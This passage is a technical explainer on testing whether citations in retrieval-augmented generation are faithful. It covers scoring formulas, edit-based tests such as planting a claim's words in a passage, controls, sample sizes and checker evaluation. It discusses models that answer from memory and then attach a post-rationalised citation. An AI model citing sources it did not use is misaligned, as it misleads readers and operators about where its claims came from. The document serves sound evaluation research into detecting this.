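# Testing whether citations in retrieval-augmented generation can be trusted: mismatched, altered and missing sources

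## What a citation in a generated answer tells the reader

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches passages for a question, and a language model writes an answer with those passages in its input. Many RAG systems also end sentences of the answer with a citation marker, usually a number in square brackets, that points to one or more of the passages. Bing Chat and Perplexity brought this format to web search, and companies such as OpenEvidence offer it to clinicians.

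Generated answers include citations because language models produce fluent statements that are false, and a reader can check a cited sentence against its source. But the same model often generates both the sentence and the citation, and the citation can be wrong too. To test citations, researchers pair a claim with a passage that does not support it, change a fact in the source, copy the claim's words into an unrelated passage, or remove the source, then observe how the verdict or the answer responds. How to interpret the results depends on what a citation should tell the reader.

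### How a system produces a cited answer

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, describe a simple version of the procedure as part of ALCE, a benchmark for cited answers. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words, short enough for a person to check. A retriever (the search component) ranks the passages by how closely they match the question, either by counting shared words or by comparing numerical representations of the texts. The top three to twenty passages, depending on the model, go into the prompt, each with a number and a title. The prompt also includes an instruction to write an accurate, concise answer that cites the passages, and two worked examples of the format. The model then writes the answer, generating the citation numbers in the same way as the words. Nothing in the procedure ensures that a citation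 number matches the passage, if any, from which the model drew the sentence.

Other systems add the citations afterwards. The model first writes an answer, with or without retrieved passages, and a separate search then looks for a passage to cite for each sentence. Gao and colleagues compared this method with the ordinary one, in which the model sees the passages and cites them as it writes. They tested an early-2023 version of ChatGPT on ambiguous factual questions. Answers written without any passages contained almost as many of the expected facts (38.3 percent against 40.4), but the passages attached later fully supported only 26.7 percent of the sentences, against 73.6 percent with the ordinary method. The model often wrote correct sentences that resembled none of the retrieved passages, so the later search had no good passage to attach. That version of ChatGPT is long out of date, but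 newer models may well have the same problem.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) calls citations added after an answer is written unfaithful by design, since they cannot reflect how the answer came about. In practice, the line between adding citations afterwards and citing while writing is less sharp. The paper counts Command R+, a Cohere model trained to write cited answers, among the systems that cite as they write. But Command R+ first predicts which passages are relevant, then which ones it should cite, then writes an answer without citations, and only then writes a version with them.

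### Two assertions and four combinations

A claim is one checkable statement in an answer, usually a sentence with its citation. A passage supports a claim if the passage, read alone, justifies the claim as worded. From a citation, a reader can infer that the passage supports the claim and that the model took the claim from the passage. Either can be true without the other, because the model can also draw on its parametric memory (what it retains from training), which often contains the answer before the model receives any passage.

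Wallat and colleagues illustrate the combinations with the question "What is the capital of Germany?", to which the model answers Berlin every time.

| Where the answer came from | Passage cited | Does it support the claim? | Did it influence the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passage naming Berlin as the capital | That same passage | Yes | Yes |
| The retrieved passages, among them one on Bonn no longer being the capital | The Bonn passage | No | Yes |
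| Parametric memory | A passage naming Berlin as the capital | Yes | No |
| Parametric memory, since the retrieved passages name only Bonn | One of the Bonn passages | No | No |

A citation is correct if the cited passage supports the claim. It is faithful if the passage also had a causal influence on the claim. If a model answers "Berlin" from memory and then attaches a passage that happens to agree, the citation is correct but post-rationalised. The reader cannot tell it from a faithful citation, because the sentence, citation number and passage would be the same.

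Post-rationalisation can also produce wrong citations. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, another retrieved passage praises Berlin's night-life. A model that already has its answer and only looks for passages containing the word "Berlin" may cite that passage too, although it contains nothing about capitals. Some earlier work uses "answer faithfulness" for what Wallat and colleagues call citation correctness, so a high score under that name may provide no evidence about whether the cited passages influenced the answer.

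Their definition has three parts. Let $A$ be the set of passages retrieved for the question, $s$ a piece of the answer that carries a citation, and $c$ the claim behind it. The pair $(s, a)$ is a faithful citation if

- $a$ belongs to $A$,
- $a$ supports $c$, and
- $a$ has a causal impact on $c$.

Requiring a cited source to belong to $A$ rules out invented sources. The difference between the statement $s$ and the claim $c$ matters when someone checks a citation. In the answer "The Emperor Penguin is the tallest or biggest penguin in the world", the citation marker may be attached only to the word "tallest", and no passage can support a bare adjective. The tester has to reconstruct and check the claim that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world. The 2024 preprint of *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues) tested whether the passage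 supports the statement, which the published version changed to whether it supports the claim.

Causal impact is the hard part, since nobody can read it off a finished answer. Wallat and colleagues therefore propose two conditions that any faithful citation has to meet:

1. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited passage, the model should either produce a different statement or reach the old one by another route, from other evidence or from memory.
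2. If someone adds irrelevant passages, the citation should not change, provided that the answer stays the same.

The "or" in the first condition affects how it can be tested. Suppose a tester changes Berlin to Hamburg in the cited passage and the model still answers Berlin. This alone doesn't show that the model ignored the original passage, because it may have relied on the passage then and on memory now. However, it should stop citing the altered passage for Berlin, since that passage no longer supports the claim. Wallat and colleagues judged current techniques for looking inside models too weak to test the first condition directly, and tested only the second, by planting a claim's words in passages that did not support it.

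Both conditions are also necessary but not sufficient. A model could answer everything from memory, then choose its sources carefully, and still appear to any outside observer to meet both conditions.

### How researchers score support

Most published citation scores deal with support. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, gave the idea a formal definition under the name Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A sentence $s$ is attributable to a source $P$ if a generic hearer would affirm "According to $P$, $s$". The sentence counts with the meaning it has in context, so "he was 25 years old" becomes "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released" before anyone compares it with the source. In their studies five annotators first judged whether they could understand the output without seeing the source.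 Then they saw the source and judged whether it fully supported everything in the output. With majority votes deciding, the score is

$$\text{AIS} = \frac{\text{number of interpretable outputs judged fully attributable}}{\text{number of outputs judged interpretable}}$$

Rashkin and colleagues deliberately do not assess whether the source is good or whether the sentence is true, so a sentence that repeats an error in its source passes their test.

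Human annotation is slow and expensive, so ALCE uses a natural language inference (NLI) model for this judgement. An NLI model classifies whether one text, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Gao and colleagues set $\phi(\text{premise}, \text{hypothesis})$ to 1 if the premise entails the hypothesis and 0 otherwise. An NLI model used this way is one kind of support checker. A person or a general-purpose language model can also be one.

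Citation recall asks whether the cited passages together support the sentence. For a sentence $s_i$ with the set of cited passages $C_i$,

$$\text{recall}(s_i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } C_i \neq \emptyset \text{ and } \phi(\text{concat}(C_i), s_i) = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where "concat" joins the passages into one text. The recall of an answer is the average over its sentences.

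Citation precision looks for citations that contribute nothing. A cited passage $c_{i,j}$ is irrelevant if it cannot support the sentence alone and the remaining citations support the sentence without it:

$$\phi(c_{i,j}, s_i) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(\text{concat}(C_i \setminus \{c_{i,j}\}), s_i) = 1$$

A citation scores 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant, and 0 otherwise; the precision of an answer is the average over its citations. The rule tolerates redundancy. Two passages that each support the sentence both score 1, because readers may welcome a second source for, say, medical advice. Some papers, among them *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024), combine the two measures into their harmonic mean:

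$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose the answer "The capital of Germany is Berlin" cites one passage that names the capital and another about night-life. The two passages together entail the sentence, so recall is 1. The night-life passage doesn't entail the sentence by itself, and the other passage does so without it, so precision is 1/2 and $F_1$ is 2/3.

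Gao and colleagues compared these automatic verdicts with human ones and found agreement in 85.1 percent of cases for recall and 77.6 percent for precision. Agreement on precision is lower partly because the NLI model cannot detect partial support, which the annotators credited. *ALiiCE* (2024) gives an example in which one passage supports a whole sentence and another supports only one of its claims. ALCE's rule marks the second citation as redundant, although it is a reasonable one to give. *ALiiCE* breaks sentences into smaller claims and scores each separately. Other researchers have replaced the NLI model with a large language model as judge, according to the survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025), which still treats human evaluation as the gold standard.

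### Why a support score cannot show where the claim came from

The formulas use only a sentence and some passages, with no information about how the model produced the sentence. The Berlin answer therefore scores a recall of 1 and a precision of 1/2 whether the model took "Berlin" from the passage or learned it in training. A better support checker would not help, because the texts it compares do not contain that information.

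In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) make a general distinction between two kinds of attribution. Corroborative attribution finds sources that support an output. It does not depend on the model, since the same sources would corroborate the same words from a different model. Contributive attribution finds sources that mattered to the production of the output, which depends on what the model would have produced without them. Worledge and colleagues define it for training documents, where the comparison requires a model trained without the document. For a large model, this takes too much compute to be practical. The comparison takes far less compute for a passage in the prompt, because one can edit or delete the passage and run the model again.

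To apply the counterfactual, a tester has to judge whether the output changed by comparing claims rather than wording. In their example, a model gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometres. If it gives 3,475,000 metres once the source is removed, the claim is the same and the source did not contribute to it. If it can only give "at least 3,000 kilometres", the source did contribute.

### When the origin of a claim matters

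For many purposes, a citation only needs to support the claim. Worledge and colleagues include question answering and fact-checking among the uses that require only corroboration. A reader who opens the cited passage and finds the claim there has what they need, however the model arrived at it. On this view, a post-rationalised citation, where the model generates the claim first and then finds a source for it, is acceptable if the source is good.

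The argument assumes that someone opens the passage and can judge it. Wallat and colleagues consider other situations, such as legal and medical questions, where the documents are complex and a simple check of the claim against the text may miss something important. Readers there are likely to rely on the source's reputation. If the claim came from the model's memory, it gains credibility from a source it did not come from, and the reader can infer little about the next answer from the agreement between passage and claim.

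The people who run such systems also have reason to care whether the model relied on a cited document, because if it didn't, correcting the document may not change the answers. Worledge and colleagues argue that a corroborating source does little to explain why a model produced a false statement, and so gives little help in correcting it. They therefore want both kinds of attribution for debugging a model and for drafting legal documents.

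The two views conflict over claims that the model draws from memory. Wallat and colleagues hold that such a claim should carry no citation, or should name "model memory" as its source. ALCE's formula gives a sentence without a citation a recall of 0, so a system that followed this advice would score lower, and its readers would lose a passage in which they could have checked the claim. A system could in principle cite the supporting passage and also disclose that the claim came from memory, but only if it could reliably tell which claims did. It is also unclear how much harm misleading citations do. Wallat and colleagues assume that citations raise users' trust, and they acknowledge that the effect of misleading ones still needs empirical study.

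## Planning the test: questions, edits, controls and sample size

Citation tests can expose different faults depending on what the tester changes. They all need suitable questions, a comparison run without the change, and enough claims to give a usable estimate.

### The tests and the access they need

| Test | What the tester changes | What should then happen | Failure it exposes | Access needed |
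|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched pair | The passage next to a claim, so that it no longer supports the claim | The support checker rejects the pair | The checker accepts passages that merely share a topic or wording with the claim | Claims, passages and the checker |
| Value substitution | A fact, throughout the retrieved passages | The system reports the new value, or stops citing the altered passages for the old one | Claims from parametric memory carry citations to passages | Passages |
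| Planted phrase | A passage that does not support the claim, by adding a few of the claim's words | The system goes on citing a passage that supports the claim | The system chooses citations by matching words | Passages |
| Removal or replacement | The cited passage, by deleting it or putting another in its place | The system cites another supporting passage, drops the citation or abstains | The claim survives with a citation that does not support it | Passages |
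| Missing citation | A finished answer, by deleting some or all of its citations | The checker or reviewer marks the claim as unverified, however good the answer | Reviewers overlook incomplete citations | Finished answers and the checker |
| Probability comparison | The whole prompt, by withholding every passage | The claimed value becomes clearly less probable | The model was already confident of the value | Model probabilities |
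| Live audit | Only the question | Every cited page exists and supports its claim | Sources are invented, dead or irrelevant | Public interface |

Value substitution, planted phrases and removal all require control over the passages in the prompt, which the operator of a RAG system has but the user of a search product normally doesn't. None of them requires access to the model's internals, because the tester only compares two answers.

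In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested ways to tell whether an answer came from the model's memory without generating a second answer. The most successful methods compared the model's probabilities with and without the passages, which requires figures that closed frontier models do not expose. They also concluded that this comparison measures whether the answer was already in the model's memory, rather than whether the model used the passages, so it is a poor substitute for editing the passages.

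### An example to carry through

Suppose a user asks, "In what year was the Eiffel Tower completed?", and the retriever returns five passages:

- [1] is from an article on the Eiffel Tower and gives 1889 as the year of completion.
- [2] is from the same article and describes the tower's height and lifts.
- [3] is from an article titled "Exposition Universelle (1889)", about the world's fair that the tower served as an entrance, and also gives 1889 as the year of completion.
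- [4] is from a biography of Gustave Eiffel and has no completion date.
- [5] is from an article on Tokyo Tower, which opened in 1958.

The system answers, "The Eiffel Tower was completed in 1889 [1]." The citation is correct, since [1] supports the claim. But it may not be faithful, because a language model can probably produce this date without any passage.

### Choosing the questions

A well-known fact such as this one is useful for catching answers from memory, but a test set of such facts would overstate how often models answer that way. Abbas and colleagues measured the difference on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. They asked the model each question without passages to see whether it could produce the value unaided, and separately replaced the value in the passages to see which one it reported. After the edit, the model kept the original value in 13.2 percent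 of the 220 claims whose value it could produce unaided, and in 2.9 percent of the 205 whose value it could not.

At those rates, the same model would have an overall rate of about 11 percent on a test set in which it knew 80 percent of the facts, and about 5 percent on one in which it knew 20 percent. A tester should therefore ask every question once without passages, sort the questions by whether the model gets them right, and report the two groups separately. Private documents, recent events and obscure places are good sources of unknown facts, such as the year a village finished its water tower.

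The run without passages also shows whether retrieval matters for these questions. In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) included such a run on 200 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one article. Qwen-3 8B answered 58 percent correctly with passages and 22 percent without them. If the two figures had been close, an unchanged answer after an edit would have been hard to interpret, because the model could have answered without the passages.

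Duplicate support can hide a model's reliance on its sources. If the tester deletes [1] and the system still answers 1889, the model may have taken the date from [3]. Jain and Vedam examined 51 HotpotQA questions for which the retriever had found at least two supporting passages. In 13.7 percent of them, the answer survived when either passage was removed alone but failed when both were removed. The tester should therefore mark every passage that supports the claim before editing anything, then edit or remove those passages both singly and together.

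The question can also contain the value. If the user had asked, "Which Paris landmark opened for the world's fair of 1889?", the model could copy the year from the question whatever the passages contained. Abbas and colleagues exclude such cases because editing the question would change what it asks. The title of [3] needs the same edit as its text, or the model can read the original year there.

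A planted-phrase test needs retrieved passages that give the model a real choice of what to cite. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, ran this test on a small instruction-tuned model and on three search agents that other groups had trained from it. For 186 of the 499 questions they took from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, all five passages came from a single document, which left the models almost no choice. One of the agents had also trained on Natural Questions. Khan and Bhuyan therefore added three datasets that none of the agents had seen in training and in which no question had all its passages from one document.

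Results from one collection may not carry over to another. Khan and Bhuyan's rates were two to five times lower on web text than on Wikipedia, for reasons they could not determine. Someone testing a deployed system should therefore draw questions from its use. Some questions give the tester nothing to edit. Abbas and colleagues needed a number that appeared in both the answer and the passages. They found one in roughly 70 percent of answers to short factual questions, but in only 16.5 percent of long explanations and 21.8 percent of answers that listed several items. Their rates therefore apply to claims with dates and figures, and may differ for other claims.

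### Freezing retrieval and fixing the format

The retriever normally runs a new search for each question. In a test, the tester saves the passages from the first run and supplies them in the same order to every later run, with the edit as the only difference. If retrieval ran again, the edit could change the search results. Words copied into [5] might raise its rank, and a false date in [1] might push it out of the top five. The answer could then change because the model had received different passages, and that change wouldn't show how the model uses the passages it receives.

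Some systems decide for each question whether to search, and that decision can be unstable. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) reports that the decision flipped often at every sampling temperature tested, from 1 down to the nearly deterministic setting of 0.

Fixing the retrieved passages limits how widely the results apply. Khan and Bhuyan turned off the agents' own searches and gave every model the same five passages. An agent trained to search again when it has too little evidence may decline to answer if it cannot search, and it might cite differently if it could choose its own sources. Khan and Bhuyan therefore limit their conclusions to fixed passages.

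The tester also has to know which citation belongs to which claim. In "The Eiffel Tower was completed in 1889 and is 330 metres tall [1][2]", either citation could belong to either fact. Khan and Bhuyan's prompt asked for exactly one citation at the end of every sentence. If any sentence broke the rule, they discarded the whole answer, because keeping the other sentences would have brought back the ambiguity. When two sources support the same claim, as [1] and [3] do for the date, the system can cite only one under this rule, so a switch from [1] to [3] between runs should not count as a failure.

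Otherwise, the prompt should stay exactly the same. When Abbas and colleagues varied the number of worked examples showing the model how to cite, the share of claims the model made from memory rose from 5.4 percent with no examples to 12.6 percent with four.

### What happens to the questions that drop out

These requirements remove a lot of data. Khan and Bhuyan's baseline model declined to answer 149 of the 499 Natural Questions items and kept to the format in 315 of the 350 it answered. On QAMPARI, a dataset of questions with several correct answers, the agent Search-R1 declined 259 of 500 questions and gave usable answers to only 186. Across all models and datasets, the share of questions declined ranged from 15 to 52 percent.

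The surviving claims come from questions the model could answer in the required format, and its citations may be better or worse on the others. Suppose 300 of 500 questions each yield one usable claim, and 24 of those claims (8 percent) fail the test. If claims from the other 200 questions would have failed at twice that rate, the rate over all 500 would be 11.2 percent. If none of them would have failed, it would be 4.8 percent. Khan and Bhuyan point out that Search-R1's rate would look too good if the questions it skipped were the hardest to cite, although they saw no sign of this in their data.

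Abstentions after the edit need to be counted separately, because the edit may have caused them. Suppose a tester removes the supporting passages for 400 claims, and the system repeats 30 of the claims with a citation that does not support them and declines to answer for another 100. The failure rate is 7.5 percent of all claims, or 10 percent of those the system still answered. Declining is a good response to missing evidence, so leaving out the abstentions makes a system that abstains look worse than it is. The simplest remedy is to publish the count for every outcome, including answers that fit none of the categories. In the value substitutions by Abbas and colleagues, 19 to 24 percent of records were undetermined, and readers who know this can work out how much those records might change the result.

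### The run without the edit

A citation can change for reasons that have nothing to do with the edit. The model may choose its words at random, two passages may support the claim equally well, or the scoring may treat a harmless rewording as a new claim. The tester therefore needs a no-edit control, meaning the same run without the edit under test, and subtracts:

$$\text{attributable rate} = P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{edit}) - P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{no edit})$$

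Suppose a tester plants a phrase in one passage for each of 100 claims, and the system cites the edited passage for 9 of them. If it cites the same passage for 3 of the 100 claims without the planted phrase, the attributable rate is 9% minus 3%, or 6 percentage points. Wallat and colleagues called for such controls but reported only raw rates for their own planted phrases. Khan and Bhuyan later added the control, and in one variant of the test the control rate was as high as the raw rate.

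The control should differ from the test only in the edit whose effect the tester wants to measure. If the tester replaces [5] with a passage from another question and also plants a phrase in it, the control must contain the replacement passage without the phrase. Otherwise the difference between the test and control results combines the effects of both changes.

Harmless edits make a useful second comparison, because any change to a prompt may disturb the output. When Jain and Vedam duplicated a passage already in the prompt, the share of correct answers stayed at 58.5 percent, but the set of passages the model reported using shifted slightly. Repetition alone can therefore cause shifts that a tester might mistake for evidence of reliance.

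The tester could also include a case in which the edit has to work, by inventing a tower, giving its completion date only in the passages, and then changing the date. The model can't have memorized the original date, so if it answers at all, it should report the new one. If the results show otherwise, the edit probably missed an occurrence of the date or the scoring is faulty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts an earlier method that included both kinds of check. That method compared two samples from the same model, where no real difference exists, and added conditions with a known effect.

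### Randomness in the answers

A language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score $l_k$ and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p(v_k) = \frac{e^{l_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{l_i/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how evenly the probability is spread across tokens. At a low temperature the model nearly always picks the highest-scoring token, and at a high one it often picks others. Greedy decoding, which corresponds to a temperature of 0, always picks the highest-scoring token.

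Khan and Bhuyan, Abbas and colleagues, and Jain and Vedam all used greedy decoding or a temperature of 0, so that any difference between two runs would come from the edit. However, the effect of an edit may depend on the temperature. Zhou, Mulhem and Schwab (2026) found in *TempPerturb-Eval* that high temperatures consistently made models more vulnerable to altered passages.

One study gave five models 600 HotpotQA questions along with the sentences needed to answer them. In three other conditions, it replaced some of these sentences with irrelevant ones from the same article, deleted some, or masked names in them. It ran every condition three times at each temperature and scored the answers by their similarity to a reference answer. Answers from GPT models began to deteriorate at a temperature of 1.4, and those from Llama models at 0.6. For GPT-4o, the gap between edited and unedited runs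 widened as the temperature rose. Replacing or deleting sentences lowered scores substantially at a temperature of 2, but masking names had little effect.

Zhou and colleagues scored whole answers, not citations, so their study does not show how temperature affects citation failures. Some answers at a temperature of 2 were also gibberish, which few operators would tolerate. DeepSeek's reasoning model hardly changed across the whole temperature range. The model may be robust to temperature, or the service may have ignored the setting. Repeated unedited runs at two temperatures would help to distinguish these explanations.

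Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, also advises against lowering the temperature merely to reduce noise, because doing so changes the behaviour under study. Suppose that at the normal temperature a model's probability of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across questions, for an average score of 2/3. At temperature 0 the model always gives its more probable answer, so it is always right on the three quarters of questions where that probability exceeds 1/2 and always wrong on the rest. Its average score therefore rises to 3/4.

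For a deployed system, the tester should use the temperature that its users get and run each question several times both with and without the edit. Greedy decoding is reasonable for testing whether an edit can change a citation at all, but it is still worth repeating some unedited runs to confirm that the system gives the same answer each time.

Miller's analysis also helps to decide how many repeats to make. If a tester asks $n$ independent questions $K$ times each and averages the scores for each question, the variance of the overall average is

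$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right)$$

$\operatorname{Var}(x)$ reflects differences between questions, and $\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]$ is the average variance between repeated answers to the same question. In Miller's example, where the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, two runs per question reduce the variance by a third compared with one, four reduce it by half, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds. Running the Eiffel Tower question a thousand times would measure performance on that question very precisely but provide almost no information about the others.

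The choice of false value adds randomness too. Abbas and colleagues tested each claim with only one randomly drawn false value, so their intervals leave out any variation that comes from that choice.

### How many claims are enough

Suppose that 30 of 400 claims fail a test, a rate of 7.5 percent. Another 400 claims from the same source would probably give a somewhat different count. A 95 percent confidence interval expresses this uncertainty, and for low rates the Wilson interval, which Abbas and colleagues use, is a good choice. With an observed rate $\hat p$, $n$ claims and $z = 1.96$, it runs between

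$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 30 failures in 400, the interval is about 5.3 to 10.5 percent. The simpler method of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a similar result here, but with 2 failures in 100 its lower limit would fall below zero.

The true failure rate can be above zero even when a test finds no failures. If the rate were 1 percent, a sample of 300 independent claims would contain no failures about 5 percent of the time, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. The same reasoning applies to a no-edit control in which the outcome never occurs.

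Comparing two systems takes more data than many testers expect. Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size if it exists, and 80 percent is a common target. With the usual 5 percent threshold for a false alarm, the number of independent claims needed from each system is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

A tester needs about 275 claims per system to distinguish a failure rate of 7.5 percent from one of 15 percent, and about 2,000 to distinguish 7.5 percent from 10 percent. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language model evaluations, includes this kind of sample-size calculation and a simulation for systems that tend to fail on the same items.

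These numbers refer to usable claims. If only 186 of every 500 questions were usable, as with Search-R1 on QAMPARI, the tester would need to start with about 740 to end up with 275.

### Claims that share a question

The calculations so far assume that the claims are independent, but claims from the same answer usually aren't, because they share a question, a set of passages and a single run of the model. In Khan and Bhuyan's data, one question could yield up to seven claims.

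Suppose that the 400 claims come from 200 questions with two claims each, and that the two always pass or fail together. The 30 failures then come from 15 questions, and the tester really has 200 observations. The 95 percent interval widens from 5.3–10.5 percent to about 4.6–12.0 percent. Real claims lie somewhere between this case and full independence, and Miller gives a standard error that adjusts for how closely they move together:

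$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c} d_i\Big)^2}$$

Here $d_i$ is the score of claim $i$ minus the average score of all $n$ claims. The formula adds up these differences within each question $c$ and then squares each sum, so the result is larger when claims from the same question tend to fall on the same side of the average. On one reading test with many questions about each text, Miller found that the adjusted standard error was three times the ordinary one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60 percent too small. Correct intervals would then be roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

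Khan and Bhuyan handle this with a cluster bootstrap. They draw whole questions at random from their data, with replacement, until they have as many as they started with, and calculate the attributable rate for that sample. They repeat this 2,000 times and take the middle 95 percent of the results as the interval. Each question is drawn with all its claims, so the samples preserve the dependence between claims from the same question. Drawing claims individually would lose that dependence and make the interval too narrow.

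### Paired runs and several comparisons

The edited and unedited runs test the same claims, so the analysis should pair the results by claim. Suppose the outcome occurs for 30 of 400 independent claims with the edit and for 6 without it, including 4 claims where it occurs both times. Then 26 claims show it only with the edit and 2 only without. The attributable rate is $(26 - 2)/400$, or 6 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of about 3.5 to 8.5. Treating the two runs as unrelated samples would widen the interval to about 3.2 to 8.8.

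Pairing can help more when the tester compares two systems, because both are likely to fail on the same questions. In the example with failure rates of 7.5 and 15 percent, about 144 shared questions would be enough, assuming one claim per question and a correlation of 0.5 between the two systems' failures. With separate questions, each system would need 275. The systems will word their answers differently, so the tester has to match their results by question. Each system also needs its own no-edit control, and the tester compares their attributable rates. Khan and Bhuyan compared each search agent with its base model in this way.

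They made 12 such comparisons, with three agents on four datasets. If no real differences existed and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5 percent threshold would be 46 percent. The Holm method guards against this by applying stricter limits to the p-values. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if no true difference exists. The smallest of $m$ p-values must be at most $0.05/m$, the next at most $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on. The procedure stops at the first p-value that exceeds its limit. With p-values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04, all three comparisons would count as significant without a correction. Under Holm, only the first does, because 0.03 exceeds $0.05/2$.

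The tester has to decide which comparisons to correct together. Khan and Bhuyan corrected for the three comparisons within each dataset. If the four datasets are independent, this still leaves up to about a 19 percent chance of at least one false alarm across them. *evalci* applies the correction to every pairwise comparison of models, including any that a user might have preferred not to report. It also offers the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences declared significant.

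Khan and Bhuyan wrote down their main outcome and comparisons before scoring, so they could not pick the most striking result afterwards. They also calculated that their samples gave 80 percent power to detect a difference of about 7 percentage points between an agent and its base model. Where they found no significant difference, they claim only that a difference that large is unlikely, and leave open whether the agents differ from the base model by a point or two.

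## Testing the support checker with mismatched claims and sources

Most citation tests rely on a support checker, so the checker should be tested first. Suppose a tester deletes a passage and the system cites another one for the same claim. If the checker wrongly accepts the new passage, the test misses a failure, and if it wrongly rejects a good one, the test reports a failure that didn't happen.

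These errors can be large enough to determine the result. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five checkers on the same cited answers to scientific questions. The share of citations judged unsupported ranged from 3 to 18 percent, and was three to six times as high with the strictest checker as with the most lenient. The checkers also disagreed about which citations to flag. On a sample of 300 cited sentences, one checker accepted 60 to 80 percent of the citations that another had flagged.

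### A ladder of mismatches

To test a checker, the tester pairs claims with passages that do not support them and counts how many pairs the checker rejects. Some mismatches are much easier to spot than others, so the test should include several levels of difficulty. The examples below use the Eiffel Tower question and its five retrieved passages. For the last example, suppose that passage [5], on Tokyo Tower, also mentions the Eiffel Tower as a possible influence on Tokyo Tower's design.

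| Mismatch | Pair the checker should reject | Matched pair it should accept |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated passage | "The Eiffel Tower was completed in 1889", with a passage on penguins | The same claim with [1], which gives the year |
| Same topic, wrong fact | The same claim with [2], on the tower's height and lifts | The same claim with [1] |
| Citations shuffled within an answer | "The tower was completed in 1889 [2]. It is 330 metres tall [1]." | The same two sentences with [1] and [2] in the right places |
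| Changed number or negation | "The tower was completed in 1887", or "was not completed in 1889", with [1] | "The tower was completed in 1889", with [1] |
| Partial support | "The tower was completed in 1889 and is 330 metres tall", with [1] alone | The same claim with [1] and [2] |
| Wording stronger than the source | "Tokyo Tower was modelled on the Eiffel Tower", with [5] | "The Eiffel Tower may have influenced Tokyo Tower", with [5] |

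A person has to read every pair of claim and source before it goes to the checker, because a mechanical rule meant to create mismatches may produce a match. For example, if shuffling moves the completion date from [1] to [3] and [3] also gives that date, the citation is still correct.

Testing with unrelated passages mainly catches set-up errors, such as a checker receiving the wrong text. Passages on the same topic are harder, partly because of how NLI models are trained. According to *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (2025), their training examples usually assume that the premise and the hypothesis refer to the same things, which may not be true of a retrieved passage. For example, such a model may label "The tower opened in 1958", from an article on Tokyo Tower, as contradicting the claim about the Eiffel Tower, even though the passage is about another building.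 The paper introduces a test set of 1,143 claims and retrieved Wikipedia sentences, with human labels for whether each pair refers to the same thing.

General-purpose language models also make mistakes when a passage is related to a claim but doesn't support it. *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a claim about a video game's soundtrack that cites a passage naming one of the game's designers. Checkers often accepted such pairs because the claim and the passage shared the game's title. In law, *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found that models accept citations to the right case but the wrong page. Shuffled citations resemble these wrong-page citations because each passage is one of the answer's own sources and supports something in it.

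Changing a number or adding "not" leaves nearly all the words in place, so a checker that relies on shared vocabulary will miss the change. Testers can use VitaminC for the same kind of contrast in natural text. It has about 400,000 claim-and-evidence pairs from revisions of Wikipedia articles. *Ev2R* (2024) describes it as containing nearly identical pieces of evidence, where one supports a claim and the other refutes it.

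The results for each kind of mismatch should stay separate, because a checker that catches easy mismatches may still miss many hard ones. Goo and colleagues used a checker that scores how well a passage supports a claim, and flagged every pair that scored below a cut-off. They chose the cut-off to catch 90 percent of mismatches in which the passage came from elsewhere in the same scientific paper. The same cut-off caught only 37 percent of the claims that people had labelled unsupported in SciFact, a collection of scientific claims and evidence. Those passages were closer to the claims, and the checker gave them an average score of 0.50, against 0.20 for the easier mismatches. Even a cut-off that caught 98 percent of the easy mismatches caught only 61 percent of the hard ones.

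### Matched true pairs

A checker that rejects everything would pass any test made only of mismatches. The tester therefore needs a matched true pair for each mismatch, as similar to it as possible except that the passage does support the claim. Two rates describe the result:

$$q_1 = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{supported}), \qquad q_0 = P(\text{reject} \mid \text{unsupported})$$

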